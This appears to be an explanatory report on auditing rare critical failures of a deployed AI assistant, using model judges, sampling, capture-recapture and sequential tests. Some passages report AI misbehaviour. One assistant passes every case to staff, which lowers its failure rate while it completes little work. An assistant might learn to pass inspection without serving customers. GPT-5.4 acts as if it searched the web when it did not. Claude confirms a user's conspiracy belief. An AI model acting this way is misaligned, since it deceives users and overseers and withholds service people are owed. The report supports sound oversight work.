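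| Very low | 97 | 5% | 50,092 | 0.2% | 3 | 1,670 hours |
| Low | 90 | 1% | 10,089 | 0.9% | 10 | 336 hours |
| High | 70 | 0.1% | 1,070 | 6.5% | 30 | 36 hours |
| Very high | 40 | 0.01% | 140 | 29% | 60 | 5 hours |

Each further failure takes longer to find as the threshold drops. Lowering it from "high" to "low" uncovers 20 more failures, at about 15 hours of reading each. The next step down uncovers only seven more, at about 190 hours each. Whether the extra reading is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed failure can do, so the insurer might accept a very low threshold for emergencies and a high one for wrong opening hours.

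A model judge makes the low threshold practical by reducing the number of flagged conversations staff must read. Suppose it confirms 90% of the real failures among the 10,089 flags and 5% of the false alarms. Staff then receive 581 conversations, of which 81 are real failures, and need about 19 hours to read them. If staff also recognise 90% of the real failures they receive, the insurer ends up with 73 confirmed critical failures.

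Of the other 27 failures, the flag missed 10, the judge missed 9 and human review missed 8. If all three tend to miss the same difficult conversations, fewer failures are missed in total, but the misses are harder to discover because the stages never disagree about them. Either way, 73 is the number of failures the insurer found, and an estimate of how many occurred has to correct for these errors.

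### The CARE pipeline

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline for finding failures by a customer-service assistant on a food-delivery platform in seven regions, including Saudi Arabia, Brazil and Hong Kong. These "Bad Cases" range from wrong refunds to cold or defensive language, so most would not be critical in an audit. An outside language model carries out most of the process. People repair faulty components, approve each new version of the assistant, and may receive cases that the software can't settle.

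A screening model first gives each conversation a suspicion score. Low satisfaction, a long dialogue or repeated requests to speak to a person can raise the score, but a conversation enters the high-confidence group only if the screening model identifies specific evidence of a defect. The judging models aren't given quality labels from other systems or the assistant's version, since they might otherwise learn to mark conversations as failures just because they came from an old version.

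Detailed analysis takes a lot of resources, so only a limited number of conversations get it. The pipeline selects the highest-scoring ones, along with some near the threshold and some with low scores or rare subjects. If it selected only the highest-scoring ones, the screener would keep finding only the kinds of failure it can already detect.

The insurer would have to choose that last group carefully. If it drew 100 conversations at random from the 989,911 without a flag, it would have about a 0.1% chance of including any of the 10 missed failures. If it had reason to think the misses were among the month's roughly 6,000 questions about emergencies, it could read 1,000 of those instead and would have about an 84% chance of finding at least one.

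The analysis answers six questions about each selected conversation. The right-hand column applies them to the insurer.

| Question | Chest-pain conversation |
|---|---|
| What did the user actually ask for? | Whether his policy covers a visit to the emergency department now |
| Which procedure did the system select? | The claims procedure |
| What did the assistant do or promise at the key points? | It told him to wait for a decision |
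| Did this break a rule? | Yes, the rule against delaying emergency care |
| Do the records contain enough evidence to judge? | Yes, the messages and retrieved documents |
| If there is a defect, what are its type, likely cause and possible fix? | Dangerous advice; a missing page; repair the search |

An independent reviewer, also a model, then challenges the analysis. The conversation ends in one of four states: a confirmed Bad Case, expected behaviour, inconclusive, or a failed inspection. Doubtful cases never count as confirmed, which protects the assistant's developers from false accusations. But when the possible failure is critical, the insurer needs doubtful cases to count as confirmed, at least until a person has looked, so an inconclusive conversation about chest pain should be among the first that a person reviews.

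Review led to different outcomes for two conversations from August 1, 2026. In one, an angry customer wanted a refund for a cancelled order, and the assistant displayed an order from a different restaurant without stating the refund's status. The system had no order number, so the rules required the assistant to ask the customer to pick the order. The reviewer rejected the first analysis, and after a correction the case was classified as expected behaviour. In the other conversation, the customer said that the assistant had the wrong order, and the assistant showed the same one again. The pipeline confirmed this as a Bad Case. The inspections took 26 and 18.5 minutes.

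The cause of a flagged failure may lie in the model, its instructions, the tools and surrounding software, the judge, or the infrastructure. Where possible, the pipeline replays the conversation and changes one of these at a time. If the judge was at fault, the pipeline discards the verdict, so looking for the cause also catches false alarms that survived review. In the wrong-order case, the look-up tool had kept returning the old order, so the inspection alone did not show how much the model was to blame.

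Jiang and colleagues used confirmed failures to retrain the assistant five times. On a test of 559 simulated conversations, the share of Bad Cases fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. GPT-5.4, the model the assistant was meant to replace, had a share of 4.60%. Real customers were about as satisfied with the final version as with GPT-5.4, and its lead of 1.7 percentage points could easily be chance.

The low percentages need caution because the rate counts only failures that the screener found and the reviewer confirmed. That makes it a lower bound if the confirmations are right, and nobody has yet reported how it compares with human ratings. The developers also tested the assistant with the same inspection method that had selected its training examples, though on different conversations, so the assistant could in principle get better at passing the inspection without serving customers better.

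A low failure rate can be misleading. In a failed experiment from the same study, one training method produced an assistant that handed customers to staff in its first reply. Its Bad Case rate was 1.88%, slightly lower than the final version's, because it did almost nothing that could be wrong, but it completed only 15.1% of the simulated cases. The insurer could likewise remove its critical failures by having the assistant refuse every question, so an auditor should always ask for a measure of completed work alongside the failure rate.

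### How well model judges agree with experts

The evidence on model judges is more limited than their wide use suggests. *Who's in Charge?* used Claude Opus 4.5 to rate conversations on a four-level scale (none, mild, moderate, severe), and more than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's. A judge that always answered "mild" would also achieve this if humans rated fewer than 5% of the test conversations severe, because "mild" is within one level of every rating except "severe". Claude certainly did better than that, but an auditor who has to separate moderate from severe needs to know how often the judge confuses those two levels.

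Disagreement among experts also limits how closely a judge can agree with them. When psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies in serious mental health situations for OpenAI, they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. OpenAI also scored its models automatically. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the new version of GPT-5 met the company's standards in 91%, up from 77%. OpenAI did not report how often the automatic scores matched the clinicians' ratings, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement a clinician would see.

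When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella studied ChatGPT's health advice, they checked only what a judge had marked as dangerous. This kind of check reveals false alarms but not misses. The insurer's auditor can test for both. She gives the judge 100 conversations that senior reviewers have rated critical and 400 that they have rated harmless, and she reports the two error rates separately. If the judge misses 10 of the 100, its true miss rate is plausibly between 6% and 17%. She has to repeat the test whenever the insurer changes the judge's model or instructions.

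The insurer also needs to know which conversations the judge is unsure about, so that people can read those. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much human review different AI systems need. The systems answered questions about 750 patient cases, such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and stated how confident they were. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To meet a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed clinicians to review 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed them to review 29.6%.

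The two systems were almost equally accurate, so the difference must come from how well the review rule picked out each system's errors. The same applies to model judges. If one judge's confidence is low mostly when it is wrong, and another's is just as high for its errors as for its correct ratings, the insurer will need far less staff time with the first judge, even if both make the same number of errors.

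The workload also depends on what counts as a failure. Chatrath and colleagues let each organisation decide whether a correct answer is enough or whether the system must also have followed the right process, such as consulting the necessary records. The stricter definition can only add failures. Suppose the assistant states the correct excess in 20,000 conversations a month without having opened the policy terms. Reading them all would take staff another 667 hours. For most topics, the insurer could review a weekly sample of these conversations. It should review every one that involves an emergency, because an assistant that was right by luck may be wrong next time.

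### Counting conversations without reading them

Some companies estimate how often a problem occurs without having staff read the conversations. Anthropic developed a tool for this called Clio, which it described in *Clio* (2024). *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can leak from such tools, breaks the process down into four steps:

1. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, such as "the user asks about cover for a hospital visit", and leaves out personal details.
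2. The software groups similar descriptions into clusters, and a model summarises each cluster.
3. It deletes clusters that contain few conversations or users, for instance fewer than 50 conversations.
4. Another model grades each summary for privacy, from 1 (contains names or places) to 5 (only general details).

The third step protects privacy but can hide critical failures. The ten customers whom the assistant told to wait with chest pain would form their own cluster, and the software would delete it for being too small. Even if the month's 100 critical failures were grouped only with each other, they could form at most two clusters large enough to keep.

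Some private details may also survive all four steps, especially if the models tend to miss the same ones. *Clio* identifies this risk and the risk that a summary reveals something sensitive about a whole community. Anthropic says it regularly audits these protections.

*Who's in Charge?*, a study of disempowerment, avoids the small-cluster problem by rating conversations one at a time before grouping them. It searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025 for ones that could lead users to false beliefs, moral judgments that aren't their own, or actions against their values. A small, cheap model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest and described the relevant behaviour, and the software then formed clusters. The counts come from the individual ratings, so they include even very rare problems.

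The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, for example when Claude confirmed a user's belief in a conspiracy against him. It occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%). In 0.048% of conversations, the user appeared to have actually adopted a false belief. That number is probably too low, because people seldom return to a chat to report what they did.

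The first filter kept almost 90% of the conversations with a moderate or severe rating, so the study missed at least a tenth of them. False alarms could matter more. The severe rate of 0.076% amounts to 1,140 of 1.5 million conversations. If the judge wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 750 of those 1,140 would be false alarms. The study's confidence intervals don't account for this kind of error, and the researchers advise against treating the rates as precise.

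The clusters did expose one such mistake. The judge was supposed to find users who treated Claude as an authority over them, for instance by calling it "Master", but in a large group of the conversations it flagged, users had ordered Claude to call *them* "Master". Nobody had to read a private conversation to notice this. An auditor can use clusters in the same way to discover what a flag is picking up.

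OpenAI published comparable estimates for ChatGPT in October 2025.

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts, plans or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

A user who sends 200 messages in a week and mentions suicide in one of them counts fully toward the share of users in the middle column but barely changes the share of messages in the right-hand column. For suicide, the definitions also differ. The share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI warns that because these events are so rare, small differences in method can change the numbers considerably, and that later figures may not be comparable.

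These are also counts of users in distress, not of failures by ChatGPT. OpenAI reports failures only as a relative change, estimating that replies about suicide and self-harm that fell short of its standards became 65% less frequent. That could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. An auditor would need the underlying rates, because at ChatGPT's scale the difference could be a very large number of people.

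### When a flag does not lead to action

A company can detect a danger correctly and still fail to prevent harm. In two cases involving OpenAI, the system flagged what a user had written, and the dispute is about what the company should have done next.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege in *Raine v. OpenAI* that the company's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, but that OpenAI neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It argued in court that ChatGPT had repeatedly urged him to seek help and that he had broken its terms of use.

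If the parents' account of the flags is right, the detection worked and the weakness was in what happened after the messages were flagged. But the number of flagged messages does not show whether any person saw them or what a reviewer would have concluded. An auditor would ask for each message's score, the threshold for human review, and a record of what happened at every step.

OpenAI has acknowledged, without referring to this case, that its safeguards sometimes did not work as intended in sensitive situations, and has said it wants to improve them in long conversations. It has since introduced "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise risks of self-harm or violence that become clear only over time. OpenAI describes this as a difficult long-term problem because the signs can be subtle and spread over many messages. A system that scores each message separately can miss a danger that would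 be obvious to someone who read them all.

The other case concerns a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada, where an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself on February 10, 2026. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025. It had considered telling the police but decided against it, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026).

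Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, describes the stages in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account, and people then reviewed it to decide whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. She writes that they closed the account but did not refer it to the police because they did not find "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral. The company contacted the police after the shooting.

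On September 21, 2026, British Columbia and a local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that reviewers recognised a credible risk and recommended telling the police, but the company's leadership declined. Sharma (2026) stresses in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that no court has tested these allegations. The case centres on a legal duty to warn that comes from a 1976 Californian judgment about a psychotherapist, and no court had yet applied that duty to an AI company.

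Both sides agree that an automatic system flagged the conversation, that people reviewed it and that no referral followed, but they disagree about what the reviewers advised. An auditor could probably resolve that quickly with a dated record of each reviewer's recommendation, the final decision and the name of the person who made it. The insurer should keep such a record for every conversation that reaches its staff, including those where it decides to do nothing.

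OpenAI had serious reasons for a high threshold. It told CityNews that an unannounced police visit can be distressing and that referrals raise privacy concerns. A low threshold would also send police to many harmless users, because very few people who write about violence go on to kill anyone. However, the threshold required signs of an imminent plan, which people who intend violence may not reveal to a chatbot.

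OpenAI has since changed its criteria so that it can refer a case even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. According to O'Leary, it began making the changes some months before the letter of February 26, 2026, with help from mental health, behavioural and police experts. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account. This is strong evidence that the old threshold was too strict by the company's present standards, but it does not show whether a referral would have prevented the shooting.

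The letter also discloses a second error. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but the company discovered that the attacker had opened another account only after the police had released her name. An auditor who followed the case only as far as the ban would have recorded a successful intervention. Auditors have to check whether an action had its intended effect, just as the insurer has to check that its repaired search function retrieves the page on emergencies.

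Outside scrutiny of OpenAI continues. Canada's AI Safety Institute gained access to the company's protocols in April and was preparing a report on them, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). In September, British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to hand over information about its policies and the attacker's interactions with its products. OpenAI has asked a court to review that order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

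*Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March the AI minister asked OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the police. This is a sensible request whenever a company loosens a threshold, because the company will have closed cases under the old threshold that it would not close under the new one. If the insurer decided in December that "chest tightness" also counts as an emergency, it should reopen the conversations that reviewers had dismissed since the summer. If it deleted its logs after 30 days, it could go back only to November.

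## How often critical failures occur

Staff at the insurer confirmed 73 of July's 100 critical failures. The auditor can't see the other 27, so she has to estimate how many there are. Most methods for this come from medicine and ecology, where researchers have long had to count patients and animals that nobody observes. For simplicity, we assume for now that reviewers recognise every critical failure they read.

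### Random sampling

Suppose the auditor picks 3,000 of the month's conversations at random, reads them and finds no critical failure. If a share p of all conversations contains one, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)^3,000. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) ≈ 0.001

When a sample of n conversations contains no critical failures, statisticians use the "rule of three" to put the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate at about 3/n. Here the limit is 3/3,000, or up to 1,000 critical failures a month at the insurer's volume, so the clean sample is weak evidence. At the insurer's true rate of one in 10,000, a sample of 3,000 had a 74% chance of containing no critical failures.

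To support a critical failure rate below one in 10,000, an auditor needs 3/n to equal 1/10,000, so she has to read n = 30,000 conversations. At two minutes each, that takes 1,000 hours. None can contain a critical failure, and a system whose true rate is exactly one in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of producing such a sample. Even a system with a tenth of that rate would show at least one failure in about a quarter of such samples. If she finds any failures, the upper limit on the rate rises.

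| Critical failures found in 30,000 conversations | Estimate per month | 95% upper limit per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 33 | 158 |
| 3 | 100 | 258 |
| 6 | 200 | 395 |

These limits are too low if reviewers overlook failures. If reviewers recognise only 80% of failures, dividing each limit by 0.8 corrects for this and raises the smaller sample's limit from 1,000 to 1,250.

The same limit applies to companies with much more data. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. They estimated that the lowest rate at which they could detect a new kind of misbehaviour was about 0.003%, which is what the rule of three gives for 100,000 conversations without a failure. They warn that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is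 unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million (the chance is about 10%).

### Stratified sampling

The auditor can divide the conversations into groups, or strata, and read a different share of each. The insurer's automatic check for emergencies has already flagged 10,089 of the month's conversations and left 989,911 unflagged. She reads all the flagged conversations and finds 90 critical failures, then reads 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged ones and finds none.

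estimated total = 90 + 989,911 × 0/3,000 = 90

upper limit = 90 + 989,911 × 3/3,000 ≈ 90 + 990 = 1,080

The check actually missed 10 failures, but her evidence is consistent with as many as about 990. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the unflagged conversations, and she spent less than a quarter of her 436 hours of reading on them.

If she had spent the same hours on 13,089 conversations from the whole month, she would typically have found one critical failure. Her upper limit would then have been about 360 instead of 1,080, but she would have had only one customer to phone. Reading flagged conversations lets her prove more failures, but she must read unflagged ones to lower the number she has to allow for. To reduce that allowance from 990 to 100, she would need to read about 29,700 unflagged conversations and find no critical failures.

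Importance sampling is a finer version of the same idea. Suppose the check gives every unflagged conversation a suspicion score, and the auditor reads one in 5 of the more suspicious ones and one in 500 of the rest. Each failure she finds then counts as 5 or 500, depending on its group. According to *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026), the ideal design would concentrate on the failures themselves, but that requires knowing them beforehand. The paper combines weights with strata to protect against unreliable scores. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) adds some ordinary random sampling to keep the weights from growing without limit.

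The method's estimate can still be badly wrong when a failure turns up where nobody expected it. One failure with a weight of 500 would raise the insurer's estimate from 90 to 590. The method in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) mostly agreed with direct counts down to a few failures in 100,000, using a single batch of 1,024 labelled outputs per estimate. But where the samples covered the failures poorly, the importance-sampling estimates were far too low, or far too high when a single rare failure dominated the result.

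### Correcting for flag errors

Reading is expensive, so the auditor might try to work out the failure rate from the number of flags alone. She needs two properties of the check. Sensitivity is the share of critical failures that it flags (90%), and specificity is the share of other conversations that it correctly leaves unflagged (99%). Flags come from real failures and from false alarms:

flag rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

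Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges. With the insurer's 10,089 flags in a million conversations, it returns the right answer:

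(0.010089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.000089 / 0.89 = 0.0001

That is one in 10,000. But the auditor has to estimate the specificity, and a tiny error ruins the result.

| Assumed specificity | Estimated critical failures per month |
|---|---|
| 98.9% | −1,025 |
| 99.0% | 100 |
| 99.1% | 1,222 |

Suppose she tests the check on 400 harmless conversations and it flags 4. The true false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.5%, so her estimate could be anything from below zero to about 8,000 failures a month. To measure the specificity precisely enough to estimate failures to within 50, she would need about 19 million harmless conversations that people had already checked. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval for the corrected estimate, but the insurer's interval would be too wide to be useful.

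The correction works well for common failures. If 5% of conversations contain the repeated greeting, a check with the same error rates flags 5.45% of all conversations. An auditor who wrongly assumes a specificity of 98.9% still estimates the failure rate at 4.9%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking the formula's denominator, Youden's J, before trusting a corrected estimate, because dividing by a small J magnifies every error. The check works well for common outcomes, but it would not help the insurer's auditor. Her J is high, at 0.89, and the estimate still fails because real failures are so much rarer than false alarms.

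Fiedler also warns that a judge's error rates can depend on which model wrote the replies. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. When Fiedler used one set of error rates to compare two models, the result could favour the wrong one with high confidence. If the insurer changes its model in July, the auditor should measure the check's errors again on the new model's replies.

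### Prediction-powered inference

A safer way to use a model judge is to let it rate all the conversations and have people check a random sample. Prediction-powered inference then corrects the judge's overall rate by its average error in the sample:

estimate = judge's rate overall + (human rate in the sample − judge's rate in the sample)

Suppose the judge finds an unhelpful answer in 6.2% of the million conversations. In a random sample of 2,000, the judge finds 120 (6.0%) and people find 100 (5.0%). The corrected estimate is 6.2% + (5.0% − 6.0%) = 5.2%.

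If people and the judge disagreed on 40 of the 2,000 conversations, the margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points. With the human ratings alone, it would be about 1.0, and people would have to read roughly 4,800 conversations to get it down to 0.6. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased even if the judge is biased. The general formula multiplies both of the judge's rates by a factor λ, which the auditor can lower when the judge adds little information.

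The method saves much less work when failures are critical and rare. In a random sample of 3,000, the emergency check would flag about 30 conversations, almost certainly all false alarms. Each extra false alarm in the sample lowers the monthly estimate by 333 failures, and the margin of error is about 3,600. The auditor would do better to set λ close to zero, but the method is then little more than ordinary random sampling.

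*Pro-Active Inference* (2026) found a related problem with methods that also let a model choose which cases people label. On one dataset, the confidence intervals contained the true value far less often than they should have. The study links this to rare events and a limited number of labels.

### Two overlapping sources

The auditor can also compare two lists of failures. Suppose a log review finds 90 critical failures, customers report 20, and 18 are on both lists. The log review found 18 of the 20 reported failures, or 90%. If it also found 90% of all the others, then its 90 failures are 90% of the total:

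estimated total = 90 × 20 / 18 = 100

Ecologists developed this method, capture-recapture, to count wild animals by marking some and seeing how many they catch again. *Hepatitis A surveillance* uses Chapman's version, which reduces the bias in small samples:

estimated total = (90 + 1) × (20 + 1) / (18 + 1) − 1 ≈ 99.6

The estimate's 95% interval runs from about 87 to 112. The two lists already contain 92 different failures, so the auditor can raise the lower end to 92.

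This is far more precise than the result from stratified sampling, but it depends on strong assumptions. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* lists four, which translate easily to the insurer:

- Both lists cover the same closed set of cases, such as all conversations in July.
- The auditor can reliably match a report to its log.
- Neither list depends on the other.
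- Every critical failure has the same chance of getting onto a given list.

The last two are doubtful here. Suppose July had 200 critical failures, 100 obvious and 100 hidden. In the hidden ones, the customer believes a wrong answer and uses none of the words the reviewers search for. The log review finds 90 of the obvious failures, customers report 20 of them, and 18 appear in both. The estimate is still 100, half the true number, because neither source could find the hidden failures.

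The estimate can also be too high. Suppose there are 100 failures and the log review finds 90. If customers report the 10 it missed and 10 that it found, the overlap is 10 and the estimate is 180. Too much overlap, which makes the estimate too low, is probably the bigger danger for the insurer. For example, the daughter's complaint led the auditor to search the logs and find failures there. She should leave findings prompted by reports out of the log list for this calculation.

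Two automatic checks are not independent sources either. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested detectors of AI-written text. Two detectors' false alarms on human text were practically independent, but their misses on one set of AI text had a correlation of 0.27. The study excluded another detector from its estimate because it shared a developer with one already included and failed the independence test. An insurer that uses two model judges from one company should expect them to be dependent too. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, so that researchers can assess the dependence between them, but only one of the studies it reviewed used three.

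A better remedy is to make one of the sources a random sample. In *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025), this is called an "anchor stream". It is independent of the other list by design, however biased that list may be. A simple estimator for this design is

estimated total = failures on the other list + new failures in the random sample / share sampled

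If the logs yield 90 failures and a 3% random sample adds one more, the estimate is 90 + 1/0.03, or about 123. If the sample adds none, the estimate is 90, and the simplest variance formula gives a margin of error of zero. This is wrong because a clean sample of 30,000 is still consistent with about 100 further failures. The anchor stream removes the dependence between sources, but the auditor still has to read many conversations.

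*A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) adds that researchers should draw the random sample after voluntary reporting has closed, so that the sampling cannot influence who reports. The insurer can follow this rule without delaying urgent phone calls, because staff handle flagged conversations separately.

### Repeated looks at the data

If an auditor tests every month whether the failure rate has risen, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. Anytime-valid tests keep this overall chance within a set limit, however often someone looks at the data and whenever they stop.

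Such a test works like a series of bets. Suppose the insurer wants to know whether the assistant still hands at least 60% of customers with emergencies to staff. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets on every such customer that the rate has fallen. After a handover, she multiplies her money by 0.8. After a conversation without one, she multiplies it by 1.3. At a rate of 60%, the bet is fair:

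0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1.3 = 1

If the rate is 60% or higher, she can't expect to gain, and the chance that her money ever reaches $20 is at most 1/20. The insurer can therefore raise an alarm at $20 with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm over the whole test. If the rate drops to 45% on the first day, she reaches $20 after about 70 customers, within a few hours.

If the drop comes months later, she will have lost nearly everything by then and will need a long time to recover. A common solution is to divide the starting money among many gamblers who begin on different days.

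Often nobody knows the normal rate. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains how conformal martingales use a comparison with earlier data instead. The software scores how strange each new case is, then computes the share of cases that are at least as strange. If nothing has changed, this share is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so nobody can expect to profit by betting on it. If replies become stranger, small shares become more common and betting on them becomes profitable.

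The unusual new replies then join the earlier data and start to look normal, so the alarm becomes less sensitive to them. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes a method that avoids this by comparing every new case with a fixed reference set. The method also adds a penalty for the uncertainty in that set.

Some changes are harmless. Prinster and colleagues describe software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If its patients become slightly younger, its predictions stay reliable, but a new microbe especially dangerous to children could make them wrong. Their method adapts to mild changes in the patients and raises an alarm when it can't adapt. For the insurer, more questions about flu in winter would be a mild change, and new advice about chest pain would be a harmful one. Like other drift detection methods, conformal martingales miss failures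 that have been equally common since launch.

All these tests detect a change only after customers have encountered it. Williams and colleagues tried to forecast failure rates before release by regenerating the last reply in real conversations with the new model and having a model judge assess it. For misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, they correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. Forecasts from recent data were off by a factor of 1.75 on average.

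Their worst error for GPT-5.4 was much larger. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of the model using its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, but the measured rate after release was 35.2. The insurer's critical failures occur in 10 of 100,000 conversations, so an error of this size could make a dangerous new model look safe. The method is more useful for common failures. Outsiders can also try it with public conversations, and the average error was a factor of 2.44 with conversations from 2023 and 2024.

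### Failure types that nobody has seen

The auditor can also estimate how likely the next conversation is to contain a kind of failure she hasn't seen before. The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of conversations read. If she reads 3,000 random conversations and six types of failure appear once each, the estimate is 6/3,000, or 0.2%. With about a million conversations a month, that would be about 2,000 of them.

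Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into an anytime-valid test in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. They prove that their upper limit on the probability of an unseen failure type holds simultaneously at every step, with a confidence the tester chooses, such as 95%. The tester can therefore check the limit after every conversation and stop when it falls below a threshold. The researchers also prove that the test eventually stops, and that it does so soon after the true probability falls clearly below the threshold. If the probability is only barely below the threshold, this test, like any valid method, can take arbitrarily long to stop.

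The basic proof requires the following:

- The tester draws conversations independently from a fixed pattern of use.
- The set of possible outputs is countable, meaning that one could in principle number them all. Text satisfies this.
- The tester recognises every failure and has a consistent rule for what counts as a new type. Seeing more failures can never turn a known type into a new one.

Extensions relax some of these requirements. The tester may deliberately sample some tasks more often if she knows by how much, and she may use a model judge if every real failure has some chance of a reliable check. In an experiment with records of coding agents and a threshold of 10%, the basic method needed 3,045 labelled sessions on average. A version with prediction-powered inference needed 896 reliable labels but went through 8,943 sessions. The labels treated as reliable also came from a model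 judge, so the experiment is a better test of the mathematics than of the labels' accuracy.

For the insurer, a 10% threshold would permit 100,000 conversations a month with unknown types of failure. A threshold of one in 10,000 would require at least 30,000 random conversations under the rule of three. The guarantee also depends on a fixed pattern of use, so it no longer applies after a new model or a change in emergency cover. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their limit ignores how serious a failure is. Testing could therefore stop before it finds a type of failure that affects only one customer in a million but could be fatal.

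### Severity-weighted rates

To include severity, the auditor could count the failures of each grade separately, multiply each count by a weight, and divide the sum by the number of conversations. The table assumes that she reads all flagged conversations to find critical failures and uses a random sample of 3,000 for everything else.

| Severity | Found | Estimate per month | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
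| Minor: repeated greeting | 150 in the sample | 50,000 | 42,000 to 58,000 |
| Moderate: wrong excess | 9 in the sample | 3,000 | 1,400 to 5,700 |
| Critical | 90 among the flagged, none in the sample | 90 | 90 to 1,080 |

With the translation weights of 1, 5 and 25, critical failures contribute only 2,250 of the 67,250 points per million conversations. If she weighted them at 1,000 instead, the total could be anywhere from 155,000 to 1,145,000 points, depending on how many critical failures she missed. She should therefore publish the rate for each grade and treat any weighted total as a supplement.

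The rates also need the right denominator. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, define risk as a combination of likelihood and severity. Incident databases can't measure this risk without data on use and reporting. The researchers compared press-based records of self-driving car incidents with the collisions that companies must report in California. When they used each source to sort months into phases such as "rapid expansion", the results matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance (kappa = 0.062).

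In the press-based data, the monthly number of incidents stayed roughly flat while the number per million miles fell. Abraham and colleagues interpret this to mean that growth in driving explains the incidents, but chance could easily have produced the fall (p = 0.274). Their argument for using rates is sound, but this example is weak evidence that the cars became safer.

The total number of conversations may be the wrong measure of exposure, even though the insurer knows it exactly. If 60 of the 100 critical failures occur in the month's roughly 6,000 conversations about emergencies, the rate in those conversations is one in 100, which is 100 times the overall rate of one in 10,000.

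## Which conclusions the evidence supports

The insurer may also ask its auditor to sign statements other than a failure rate, for instance that a safety check works or that the assistant harmed nobody. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) argues that people can check a claim only if it specifies four things in advance: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. By this standard, "Our assistant is safe" cannot be checked because it specifies none of the four.

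Seven kinds of conclusion come up most often, and each needs different evidence.

| Conclusion | Sufficient evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A failure happened | The full log of one conversation, with the system version | Signs that someone altered the log, or that the "customer" was an employee running a test |
| It happens at a given rate | A random sample, or a search plus a random sample of the rest | Missing logs; reviewers who overlook failures |
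| A control exists | The configuration of the live system, which the auditor has inspected | The control runs only in the test system or for some customers |
| The control works | Failures found without the control's help, most of which it also caught; a record of what staff did next | Failures it missed; flags that nobody acted on |
| The system caused a harm | Evidence that the person acted on the reply, and of what would otherwise have happened | The person had already decided to wait |
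| No critical failure of a kind exists | A technical barrier that makes it impossible, which the auditor has tested | A single case |
| One system is safer than another | The same or randomly divided conversations, with the same reviewers and severity rule | Different customers; a more thorough search on one side |

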